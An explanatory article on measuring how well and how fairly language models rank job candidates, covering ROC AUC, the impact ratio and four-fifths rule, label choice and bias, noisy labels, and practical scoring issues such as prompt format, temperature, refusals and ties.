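# ROC AUC and fairness in judging language models that match candidates to jobs

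## What ROC AUC and the impact ratio measure in resume screening

In resume screening, an employer decides which applicants to consider further. Employers have automated parts of this process for years, and some now use large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, to judge how well a resume fits a job description. People who test these models want to know whether they rank suitable candidates above unsuitable ones, and whether they treat groups of candidates alike, such as women and men or Black and white applicants. The standard measure of ranking is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC, or just AUC). There are several measures of how equally a model treats groups, and the most familiar in the United States is the impact ratio.

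Concern that screening tools treat some groups unfairly is older than language models. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that marked down resumes containing the word "women's". The company had trained the tool on its own past hiring, in which men held most of the technical jobs. Such a tool might well have scored high on accuracy when tested against the company's records, because they had the same bias.

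### How a model screens a resume

The model scores one resume against one job description at a time. In *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching*, Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2025) put the two texts into a prompt that asked the model to identify the job's key requirements, assess the candidate against them, and answer with a single number from 1 to 10. They defined a 1 as a candidate whose background does not fit the job, a 4 or 5 as one who meets part of the requirements with notable gaps, a 6 or 7 as one with only minor gaps, and a 10 as a close fit. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), who work for the hiring-software company Eightfold, gave their models longer instructions with six criteria to reason through, including seniority and earlier job titles.

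To turn scores into decisions, an employer needs a cut-off, the score at or above which a candidate goes forward. The cut-off can be a fixed number, such as 7, or it can depend on the applicants. Anzenberg and colleagues, for example, used the median of each model's scores. Moving the cut-off changes who goes forward, sometimes drastically, even though the model and its scores stay the same.

A test also needs a label for each candidate-job pair that records whether the candidate is suitable. The test treats this label as the truth. Anzenberg and colleagues, for example, used hiring records and counted candidates as successful if they had reached an on-site interview, received an offer or been hired.

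### The ROC curve and the area under it

Suppose a model has scored eight candidates for one job. The four with the label "suitable" got 9, 8, 7 and 7. The four with the label "unsuitable" got 8, 7, 5 and 4. The scores clearly have something to do with suitability, but no cut-off separates the two sets cleanly:

| Cut-off | Suitable candidates selected | Unsuitable candidates selected |
|---|---|---|
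| 10 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 8 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 7 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The ROC curve plots this table. The horizontal axis shows the share of unsuitable candidates selected, the vertical axis shows the share of suitable candidates selected, and each cut-off gives one point. The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where no one is selected, and ends in the top right, where everyone is. A good model's curve climbs steeply at the start because lowering the cut-off lets in suitable candidates before unsuitable ones.

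The AUC is the area under that curve, in a square with sides of length 1. In the example, the area is about 0.094 between 0 and 0.25 on the horizontal axis, 0.1875 between 0.25 and 0.5, and 0.5 between 0.5 and 1, where the curve runs along the top of the square. The total is about 0.78.

There is a second way to the same number, and it is the one to keep in mind when reading an AUC. Compare every suitable candidate with every unsuitable one, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons. Give a comparison 1 if the suitable candidate scored higher, ½ if the two tied and 0 if the unsuitable candidate scored higher. The suitable candidate with a 9 wins all four comparisons. The one with an 8 ties once and wins three times, for 3.5. Each of the two with a 7 loses to the 8, ties with the 7 and beats the 5 and the 4, for 2.5 apiece. That adds up to 12.5 out of 16, or 0.78 again. In symbols, with *s* for the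 score of a random suitable candidate and *u* for that of a random unsuitable one:

AUC = P(*s* > *u*) + ½ P(*s* = *u*)

The graph shows why the two routes agree. As the cut-off comes down, the curve moves a quarter of the way to the right each time an unsuitable candidate gets through. Its height there is the share of suitable candidates who scored higher than that unsuitable one. The strips under the curve therefore add up to the share of comparisons in which the suitable candidate scored higher. Where a suitable and an unsuitable candidate have the same score, the curve runs diagonally, and the triangle under the diagonal adds the half point.

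An AUC of 1.0 means that every suitable candidate scored above every unsuitable one. An AUC of 0.5 is the chance level. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a model that gives every candidate a 7 also gets 0.5 because all its comparisons are ties. Below 0.5, the ranking is wrong more often than right. Reversing the scale of a model with an AUC of 0.3 would raise its AUC to 0.7, so if the AUC is far below 0.5 in a large test, the tester should first check for a reversed scale or swapped labels. In a small test, an AUC slightly below 0.5 may be due to chance alone.

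The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays at 0.78 if every score rises by a point or the scale is stretched. The share of correct decisions also depends on the cut-off. In the example, a cut-off of 7 puts six of the eight candidates on the correct side, and a cut-off of 9 puts only five there, while the AUC is the same in both cases. An AUC of 0.78 therefore doesn't mean that the model gets 78% of candidates right.

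### Where the AUC came from, and why testers compare models with it

Radar engineers devised the ROC curve during the Second World War to detect enemy objects, and psychologists then used it to study how people perceive faint signals. In that field, David Green and John Swets proved that the area under the curve equals the probability that a person given two stimuli, one pure noise and one containing a signal, correctly tells which is which.

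Medicine had a similar problem in detecting disease on scans. McNeil, Weber and Harrison (1977), in *Use of signal detection theory in examining the results of a contrast examination*, applied the ROC curve to an X-ray examination of patients with Hodgkin's disease and recommended it for measuring differences in how well diagnostic methods find disease. Five years later, Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained the area under the curve to radiologists with an example that resembles resume screening. A single reader had rated 109 CT images, one by one, from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). The disease was present in 51 patients and absent in 58, which gives 2,958 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. Each pair scored 1 if the diseased patient's image had the higher rating, ½ if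 the ratings were tied, and 0 otherwise. The average was an AUC of 0.893. The reader never saw two images side by side. Hanley and McNeil explained that the calculation reconstructs the pairs afterwards from separate ratings, as it does when a model scores resumes one at a time. They also stressed that the result requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

By the 1990s the AUC had come into use in computer science, where Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve in the Evaluation*, examined it as a performance measure for learning algorithms. It is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on how high each model's scores tend to be. One model may give most applicants a 7 or an 8, and another a 4 or a 5. Applying a cut-off of 7 to both would mostly show which model gives higher scores, while the AUC shows which one ranks applicants better. Iso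 and colleagues could therefore compare twelve models of very different ages and from different makers on a single scale.

The AUC covers all possible cut-offs, including many that no employer would use. A company with 300 applicants and ten interview slots cares about the far left of the ROC curve, where two models with equal AUCs can differ considerably.

The AUC also does not depend on the share of applicants who are suitable, which testers call the base rate and usually calculate separately for each group of candidates. In the example, the base rate is one half, and a cut-off of 7 selects six people, four of them suitable. If the real applicant pool had ten times as many unsuitable candidates, with the same spread of scores, the AUC would still be 0.78. But the same cut-off would select four suitable candidates and twenty unsuitable ones, so only one in six of the selected candidates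 would be suitable.

### Selection rates, the impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Unlike the AUC, the impact ratio depends on the cut-off score. A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who reach the cut-off. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Say 60 men and 40 women apply, and 24 of the men and 12 of the women reach the cut-off. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

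The threshold for a worrying impact ratio is a matter of convention. People now use the name "four-fifths rule" for a standard in the employee selection guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal enforcers will generally take this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages that group. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below four-fifths, or 0.8, so it is a warning sign under this rule.

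The EEOC hedged the rule in both directions. A smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance. The example shows why the hedge about numbers matters: had one more woman reached the cut-off, the ratio would have been 0.81 and the warning would have vanished. (The agency now plans to rescind these guidelines, a statement of intent that, as the National Law Review pointed out, does not change existing law; according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal has gone to the White House for review.)

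The impact ratio doesn't use labels, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. If a model selects exactly the candidates labeled suitable, each group's selection rate equals its base rate. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the impact ratio is 0.6, well below the usual threshold of 0.8, even though the model made no mistakes according to the labels. The labels may themselves be unfair. Unfair selection can also produce a perfect ratio of 1, for example if an employer takes the best-qualified 40% of the men and a random 40% of the women.

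The name-swap test avoids the problem of differing base rates by holding qualifications fixed. The tester scores the same resume several times, under names or other signals that suggest different groups, and looks for systematic differences in the scores. Iso and colleagues made 80 versions of every candidate–job pair this way, varying the candidate's name and college.

### Two extreme scorers

A model that ignores the resume and gives each candidate a random score from 1 to 10 would do well on common fairness measures. In a large pool, every group would reach any given cut-off at about the same rate, so the impact ratio would be close to 1. A name-swap test would find no systematic difference either, because the score doesn't depend on the name. But the model's AUC would be 0.5, which means it ranks suitable candidates above unsuitable ones no better than chance. Iso and colleagues measured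 AUCs of around 0.50 for four of the older models they compared, including the first two generations of Meta's LLaMA. They point out that even a fair model is useful in hiring only if it reliably finds the suitable candidates.

Now take a model that judges qualifications flawlessly and then subtracts two points from every woman's score. Suitable men get a 9 and unsuitable men a 5; suitable women get a 7 and unsuitable women a 3. There are as many women as men, and half of each group is suitable. Every suitable candidate still scores above every unsuitable one, so the AUC is 1.0. What becomes of the women depends entirely on the cut-off:

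| Cut-off | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 7 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

With a cut-off of 8, the model rejects every woman despite its perfect AUC. With a cut-off of 7, a name-swap test would still detect the penalty, but the selection rates would not reveal it. If the penalty is raised to four points, a suitable woman scores 5, the same as an unsuitable man. The AUC falls only to 0.875, because suitable men still outscore all unsuitable candidates, suitable women still outscore unsuitable women, and only suitable women and unsuitable men tie. That AUC is higher than that of any model Anzenberg and colleagues tested.

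They tested nine general-purpose language models on roughly 10,000 real candidate–job pairs and found that models with similar AUCs could have quite different impact ratios. The AUCs were all between 0.74 and 0.77, but the lowest impact ratio for any racial group ranged from 0.64 in one model to 0.81 in another. OpenAI's GPT-4o selected women and men at almost the same rate, 68.4% and 68.2%, but it selected 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates, an impact ratio of 0.77.

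That last figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, partly because its margin of error of ±0.07 extends past the four-fifths threshold. Anzenberg and colleagues also removed names and other personal details from the resumes before any model scored them, so the gap must come from something else in the text. The models could be penalizing wording or career paths that are more common in one group, or these applicants could really have differed in how well they fitted the jobs they applied for. The impact ratio would be the same in either case, and the overall AUC can't distinguish between the two explanations because it pools all the candidates.

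## Choosing the candidate–job pairs and deciding who counts as suitable

Before computing an AUC, a tester has to choose candidate–job pairs and find a label for each. These choices can change the AUC more than switching models would.

The same model can get a different AUC when the pool of candidates changes. In the first example, the scores of eight candidates gave an AUC of 0.78. Suppose a recruiter had already removed the two weakest candidates, who were unsuitable and scored 5 and 4. The four suitable candidates would still have 9, 8, 7 and 7, but the remaining unsuitable ones would have 8 and 7, and the AUC would drop to 0.56. If instead the recruiter had removed no one, and four more people with no relevant background had applied and scored 1 each, the AUC would be 0.89.

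Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-BENCH*, found a similar effect when they tested twelve recent language models on whether two job descriptions were alike. The models correctly classified at least 99.5% of unlike pairs from different occupational categories, but wrongly classified 77% to 95% of unlike pairs from the same category as similar. A tester who fills the unsuitable half of a test by matching accountants with nursing jobs will therefore get an inflated AUC. The unsuitable candidates should come from the pool that the model will actually screen, whether that is everyone who applies or only those who passed an earlier check.

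### Four kinds of label

The most direct way to get labels is to have people read each resume beside the job description and mark it as a match or not. This works for any pair, including candidates whom no employer ever considered. But people often disagree. In *Resumes suck. Here's the data*, Lerner found that people who judged the same resumes agreed only slightly more than they would by chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Clear rules seem to help. Yang and colleagues gave their annotators shared guidelines, and two people who independently judged the same 125 pairs reached 0.86 on a similar scale. But the guidelines then determine much of what counts as suitable. Annotators also see only the text that the model sees, so a high AUC shows that the model judges resumes much as they do, but it is little evidence of how well the candidates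 would do the job.

Anzenberg and colleagues used past employer decisions, which a company already has, as labels. A high AUC against such labels shows that a model can predict what the company would have done, but it doesn't show that the company would have been right.

Records of past behavior can also mix several things under one label. Yang and colleagues had their twelve models judge, yes or no, whether candidates fitted jobs in two sets of pairs. Experts had read and labeled the 486 pairs in one set. The labels for the 900 pairs in the other set came from activity records in a public recruitment data set. With yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the share of suitable candidates accepted and the share of unsuitable candidates rejected. The models had the same instructions for both sets, but the AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95 on the expert-labeled pairs and between 0.52 and 0.57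 on the others.

The labels probably explain much of the gap, though differences between the texts in the two sets may also contribute. Of the 422 pairs labeled unsuitable in the larger set, 207 were cases in which someone had looked at the job and not applied. Zhao and Wei (2026) point out in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* that people may not apply because they lack interest or expect a rejection, not only because the match is poor. Yang and colleagues also trained a simple word-based classifier on the job descriptions alone, and it reached 0.63, more than any of the language models. So the labels must have depended partly on the job, regardless of the candidate.

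In a known-superiority pair, the tester knows which resume is better because they changed the qualifications themselves, so nobody has to judge a whole candidate. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) start with a resume that exactly meets a job's requirements, then remove some of those qualifications or add preferred ones. They consider human decisions a poor baseline because people may be mistaken or biased.

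*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) applied the same idea to models that scored each resume separately. Chen and Xiao took 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, and created six fictional candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. The best of six small open models, Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of the pairs. Two keyword-matching methods did so in 48.8% and 47.6%. These figures resemble AUCs, but ties earned no half point, so a model that gave everyone a 7 would get 0 instead of 0.5.

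Constructed resumes also let a tester change one thing at a time. When Chen and Xiao changed the wording or layout of the resumes but kept the qualifications the same, 29.6% of the best model's comparisons came out differently. Some of these were between equally qualified candidates, where a small change in score is enough to change the result. This effect would be hard to find in hiring records, because real applicants rarely submit the same qualifications in several styles.

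These pairs cover only easy choices. Employers must often decide between one candidate with more experience and another with a rarer skill, and this way of building pairs gives no correct answer in those cases. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat success on their pairs as necessary but not sufficient for good screening, since a model that passes may still be bad at choosing between candidates with different strengths.

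Employers ultimately want to know who will do the job well and stay. No published study seems to have tested language-model scores of resumes against later job performance or retention. The nearest ones concern interviews. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) examined 4,372 past candidates who had talked to an AI interviewer and then had a final interview with a human. Adding the AI's report to conventional information about the candidates raised the AUC for predicting who passed the human interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior roles, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other roles. The label is still a human decision, and the researchers had no data on productivity or retention after hiring.

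An experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs measured retention. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, people interviewed by a voice AI were 17% more likely to be at work after 30 days than those interviewed by a human. But humans assessed all the applicants and made the hiring decisions, so the experiment compared two ways of interviewing and did not test an AI's scores. It also provides little evidence about performance, since Zhao and Wei note that only a subset of those hired had performance records.

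Labels from later stages also limit the AUC a model can reach. In one experiment by Aka and colleagues, the AI rated about 21% of the candidates who completed its interview "Not Familiar" with a required skill they had listed on their resume. A model that reads only resumes has little chance of detecting this, so even an excellent one would have an AUC below 1.0 if the labels came from interviews.

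### RecruitBench: one model, two very different AUCs

Sood's *RecruitBench*, a Stanford benchmark from 2026, shows how far apart two AUCs for the same model can be. It covers 1,594 candidates for 18 roles at startups. Professional recruiters had found and checked all the candidates and submitted them to the companies, so none had simply applied. Sood counted candidates as suitable if they reached at least a first interview, which 496 of them (31.1%) did. The share ranged from 11.8% for the most selective job to 52.7% for the least selective. Sood kept 470 candidate–job pairs for testing and used the rest to tune cut-offs and to supply examples of earlier candidates.

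The language model was OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In one version, Sood gave it only a prompt. In others, Sood also gave it examples of similar candidates whom the company had accepted before, or had it judge as a "persona" of the hiring manager. Sood built the persona from a transcript in which the manager described the ideal candidate. Sood then ran all versions on 26 synthetic resumes as well.

| Method | AUC on real candidates | AUC on synthetic resumes |
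|---|---|---|
| Length of the resume | 0.467 | |
| TF–IDF (word overlap) | 0.483 | |
| BM25 (word overlap) | 0.510 | |
| Keyword rules | 0.545 | |
| GPT-5.2, prompt alone | 0.620 | 0.954 |
| GPT-5.2 with similar accepted candidates | 0.630 | 0.938 |
| GPT-5.2 with hiring manager's persona | 0.660 | 0.974 |
| GPT-5.2 with both | 0.685 | 0.980 |

On the real candidates, the language model clearly did better than the keyword methods, but it was far from reliable. Even the AUC of 0.685 may slightly overstate how well it ranked people for a given job. Sood computed the AUC over all 18 jobs at once, so most comparisons were between candidates for different jobs. A model could raise its AUC by scoring everyone higher for the less selective jobs, and part of the improvement from the persona may have come from this.

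One reason for the gap between the columns is that the recruiters had already removed most of the easy cases. The people they submitted all looked plausible on paper, much like the candidates on the shortened list in the eight-candidate example. That would also explain the weak results of the keyword methods, because counting terms can't separate candidates if recruiters submit only people whose resumes contain the right ones.

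The synthetic resumes were easy by comparison. Sood had a language model write them to fit scenarios such as a perfect match, a missing hard requirement or a long list of skills without evidence, and fixed in advance the range in which each score should fall. There were only 26 of them. Two versions of GPT-5.2 found 0.889 of the suitable resumes, or eight out of nine, which leaves 17 unsuitable ones and 9 × 17 = 153 comparisons between a suitable and an unsuitable resume. The best version got the equivalent of 3 comparisons wrong and the worst 9.5. Showing the model similar accepted candidates helped slightly on the real data and hurt slightly on the synthetic resumes, but the difference on the synthetic resumes was only two and a half comparisons.

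Sood's results also illustrate a problem with the F1 score, which testers often give alongside the AUC or instead of it. F1 combines precision, the share of selected candidates who are suitable, with recall, the share of suitable candidates who are selected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A rule that accepts everyone has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of suitable candidates in the data. Sood's "accept all" rule had a precision of 0.311, which gives an F1 of 0.475, while the keyword rules had an F1 of 0.470. An employer choosing by F1 would therefore interview everyone instead of using the keyword rules, even though the keyword rules ranked candidates a little better than chance and "accept all", with an AUC of 0.500, doesn't rank them at all.

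Sood presents these figures as results on the 470 test pairs, but the share of suitable candidates in those pairs was 0.302, not 0.311. One method also had a recall of 0.998, which isn't possible with the roughly 142 suitable candidates in the test pairs. The simple methods therefore seem to have been run on all 1,594 pairs, so the comparison with GPT-5.2 may not be on exactly the same people.

### What random errors in the labels do to an AUC

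The third reason for RecruitBench's low AUCs is that some of the labels are probably wrong. Sood acknowledges that recruiters' incentives, company politics and market conditions can influence who gets an interview. If these influences are random across candidates, a tester can calculate their effect.

Suppose that half of the candidates are suitable, and that a share *e* of the labels in each half is wrong. Draw one candidate labeled suitable and one labeled unsuitable. With probability (1 − *e*)², both labels are right, and the comparison comes out as the true AUC would predict. With probability *e*², both are wrong, and the comparison counts backwards. Otherwise exactly one label is wrong. Both candidates are then really suitable or both really unsuitable, and the comparison is a coin toss. Together this gives:

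observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2*e*) × (true AUC − 0.5)

For a true AUC of 0.90 and *e* = 0.2, the three parts are 0.64 × 0.90, 0.04 × 0.10 and 0.32 × 0.5, which add up to 0.74. A good model then looks mediocre because of its labels:

| Wrong labels | True AUC 1.00 | True AUC 0.90 | True AUC 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

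Random labelling errors pull every AUC towards 0.5, but apart from chance variation they don't change which of two models scores higher. They do shrink the gap between the models, so a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.12 when 20% of the labels are wrong. A tester who only wants to pick the better model can tolerate these errors if the test is large enough to detect the smaller gap.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved a more general version that also holds when suitable candidates are rarer than unsuitable ones. If α is the share of candidates labeled suitable who are really unsuitable, and β is the share labeled unsuitable who are really suitable, then:

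observed AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β) / 2

The same rate of label errors lowers the measured AUC more when few candidates are suitable. If 172 of 1,000 candidates are suitable, and 21% of the labels are wrong among both the suitable and the unsuitable, then 136 suitable and 174 unsuitable people are labelled "suitable". Together they make up 31% of the candidates, the same share as in RecruitBench. A model with a true AUC of 0.98 would score only about 0.69 on these labels. Random errors could therefore explain the whole gap between Sood's synthetic and real results, but only if more than half of the people who got interviews were unsuitable. That share seems high, so the recruiters' earlier selection probably contributes to the gap too.

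The formulas hold only if the errors are random. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, call it restrictive to assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. In hiring, labels are presumably wrong more often for borderline candidates than for obvious ones. If the model also gives borderline candidates middling scores, the errors will lower its AUC by less than the formulas predict.

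### Candidates whose outcome nobody knows

Some labels are missing because a company learns how an interview went only for the people it interviewed, and how well someone works only for the people it hired. All 4,372 candidates in Aka and colleagues' historical data had reached a final interview. Sood's data includes an outcome for every candidate the recruiters submitted but omits the people they passed over.

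A tester can leave out the people without an outcome, but the AUC then measures only how well the model ranks those who got through the earlier selection. The AUC among all applicants may be much higher or lower. For example, a company that has only hired graduates can't learn from its own staff records whether a degree matters.

The tester can instead count the missing people as unsuitable, which Zhao and Wei list among the failures to avoid. Menon and colleagues' formula shows how much this can distort the AUC. If everyone labeled suitable really is (α = 0), but 20% of those labeled unsuitable would have turned out well had the company interviewed them (β = 0.2), a true AUC of 0.90 appears as 0.82. This calculation assumes that the company chose its interviewees at random from among the suitable candidates, but it actually chose them by their resumes, the same text that the model reads.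 A model that favors the same kinds of resumes as the company will therefore get a higher AUC than one that identifies good candidates the company used to overlook.

The direct remedy is to interview a random sample of the people the company would normally reject, without telling the interviewers which ones they are. Aka and colleagues took a related precaution in their experiments, where the hiring managers did not know whether the recruiter who had shortlisted a candidate had seen an AI report. The extra interviews are expensive, but they provide labels for the part of the pool that has none in the company's records.

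### When past decisions were biased

Amazon's recruiting tool learned from records of a mostly male workforce. This kind of bias in a test's labels is worse than random error because it can make the wrong model score highest.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, and half of each group is suitable. The company interviews all the suitable men but turns down the 25 suitable women who have taken a career break and records them as unsuitable. Model A ignores career breaks and gives every suitable candidate a 9 and every unsuitable one a 3. Model B does the same, except that it gives every woman with a career break a 3.

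| | AUC against true suitability | AUC against the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Model B | 0.875 | 1.00 |

Model B gets a perfect AUC by copying the company's bias. Because the errors in the records are biased, a larger test only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Random errors would have lowered both AUCs but kept model A ahead, and a larger test would have made its lead clearer. Computing the AUC separately for women and men doesn't help either. Against the records, model A gets 1.00 among the men and 0.83 among the women, so the fair model seems worse at judging women, while model B gets 1.00 in both groups.

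Removing names from the resumes, as Sood did, doesn't solve the problem, since the career break is still visible. Sood also says that real hiring decisions aren't necessarily free of bias.

Labels that a tester makes up can contain bias too. In RecruitBench's synthetic set, a candidate with an unfamiliar overseas background is supposed to score between 3 and 5 out of 10 for a US role. A model that marks candidates down for having foreign employers and universities would meet that expectation, and it might well put immigrants at a disadvantage.

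Known-superiority pairs offer a partial check because their labels don't come from anyone's past decisions. If a model predicts a company's choices well but often fails to give the higher score to a candidate who has all of the other's qualifications and more, it has probably learned something from those choices besides qualifications. The check works only if the job description lists the right requirements. Model B would pass it whenever neither resume mentioned a career break, so the tester would have to include some resumes that mention one.

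## Getting scores from the model and computing the AUC

Once the tester has labelled pairs, they run each one through the model, collect the scores and compute the AUC. The AUC depends partly on how the tester writes the prompt, treats ties and combines results from different jobs, and some of these choices can give a useless model a respectable score.

### The prompt and the scale

The tester should choose the prompt and the scale before computing any AUC, then use them unchanged for every pair. If the tester tries ten prompts on the test pairs and reports the best AUC, that result will be partly luck, so the tester should do any experimenting on other pairs. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) fixed their prompts in advance when they audited five models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They also wrote two paraphrases in advance to check whether the wording mattered, and found no detectable difference.

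The prompt should explain what the scores mean and how to format the answer. For example, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a prompt for resumes that asked for a score from 1 to 10, described the levels of fit in words, and required a short structured answer containing only the score.

Each pair should go to the model in a separate call, because the order of candidates can affect the result when a model is given several at once. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download. All four picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, candidates at the top of the list had a slight advantage instead, so a tester can't assume which position helps and correct for it.

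Roy and colleagues also compared scales. For each of 14 jobs in India, they wrote a resume that met exactly the stated requirements, then made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. That gave 210 resumes. The table shows in how many of the 14 jobs a model's average judgment fell after the removal of one required qualification:

| Model | Yes or no | 1 to 5 | 0 to 100 |
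|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 |

This comparison favors the 0–100 scale, because an average score nearly always moves a little, while yes-or-no answers can easily stay the same. A model that reacted at random would get about 7 out of 14 on the 0–100 scale. All four models still did clearly better than that, and yes-or-no answers missed a lot. For example, MiniMax-M3's average score for a software engineer fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, yet the model shortlisted both versions every time.

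### Formatting the prompt and the resume

The technical format of a prompt can matter more than its wording. Developers train chat models on conversations in a layout called the chat template, which uses special markers to show where each message begins and ends. Commercial services add the template automatically, but a tester who runs an open model on their own computer can easily leave it out.

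Chen and Xiao ran three of their six models with and without the template. With it, the share of known-superiority pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher rose from 0.622 to 0.781 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.321 to 0.551 for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 0.287 to 0.576 for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Changing only the wording seems to have less effect. Castleman and colleagues tried three versions of their prompts and got similar results with each.

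The format of the resume also affects the score. Chen and Xiao wrote the resumes of their 102 fictional candidates in five forms: the original with bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in the polished prose AI tools produce, and one with the errors that occur when software extracts text from a file. An automatic check for changed facts removed 5 of the 510 versions. Chen and Xiao then made 1,000 comparisons between candidates using resumes in a new form and checked each against the same comparison with the original resumes.

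Mistral 7B gave a different result in 41.4% of comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B in 29.6%. The chat template didn't reliably reduce these changes. Gemma ordered candidates much better with it, but the share of its comparisons that changed rose from 36.3% to 45.6%. For Qwen2.5 7B, damaged layout changed the most comparisons (47.2%) and extra wordiness the fewest (25.2%). An AUC from clean text may therefore not hold for real applications, so a tester should give the model text from the same file converter that the employer uses.

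### Calling the model more than once

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each according to probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same score. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes its outputs at this setting as deterministic.

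*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why scores can still vary in practice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a sum depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order depends on which other requests the server is handling. When two scores are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one the model outputs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 models on essays and found that only one was fully deterministic at temperature 0.

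At higher temperatures, a model's ratings of the same text vary widely. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models rate the same texts ten times each at temperature 0.7. The most consistent models gave their most frequent rating 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent only 40% to 50%.

Averaging several calls makes the score steadier. Roy and colleagues called each model 20 times for every resume, even at temperature 0, for a total of 16,800 evaluations. But individual scores can still vary between runs when the averages are stable. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), one model's averages had a reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, although its repeated runs gave a response exactly the same score only 72% of the time. In hiring, the AUC over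 hundreds of candidates might barely change between runs even if the result for someone near the cut-off changes from pass to fail.

The tester should therefore call the model the way the employer will. If the employer calls it once per applicant, the AUC should come from single calls, since averages of 20 would make the tool look better than it is. Repeating the test a few times shows how much the AUC varies. More calls also can't correct a consistent mistake. *LLM Judges as Raters* says that "replication sharpens a biased estimate." If a model consistently undervalues a qualification, the average score will still be too low, however many calls the tester makes.

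### Refusals and malformed answers

Some calls return no usable score because the model refuses, writes an explanation without a number, or hits a length limit before giving the score. The software that reads the answer can also record the wrong score. For example, if it takes the first number it finds, it reads "5 years of experience, score 8" as a 5.

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed one retry. Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or a no, recorded any answer with neither word as a failure, and left it out of the analysis. Excluding failures does little harm when they are rare, as in Roy and colleagues' audit, where 16,769 of the 16,800 calls were usable.

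When the model often fails to return a score, leaving out the unscored candidates can make the AUC too high. Suppose the AUC is 0.80 among the candidates who have scores, but the model returns no score for 10% of the suitable ones, perhaps because their resumes are too long. If the employer's software puts them at the bottom of the list, they lose every comparison, and the AUC of the whole system is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. The tester should treat failures as the employer's system would and report how many there were among suitable and unsuitable candidates.

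### Ties

A model that answers with whole numbers from 1 to 10 will give many candidates the same score. Each tie counts as half a point in the AUC, but some testers count ties differently. In the first section's example with eight candidates, the result falls from 0.78 to 11 / 16 = 0.69 if ties count as zero, and rises to 0.88 if they count as wins.

The missing half points make Chen and Xiao's figures hard to compare with an AUC. If 43% of the pairs were ties, half points would raise Gemma's 0.287 without the chat template to 0.50, the chance level, so the low figure may not mean that the model preferred weaker candidates. Part of the improvement from the template could also come from fewer ties. With half points, Llama 3.1's 0.622 could rise to as much as 0.81 and its 0.781 to as much as 0.89, depending on how many of the other pairs were ties. The 29.6% of comparisons that changed also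 includes ties that became wins and wins that became ties, so the share of complete reversals may be lower. Castleman and colleagues' measure needs the same caution, because it counts a model's refusal to choose between unequal candidates as an error.

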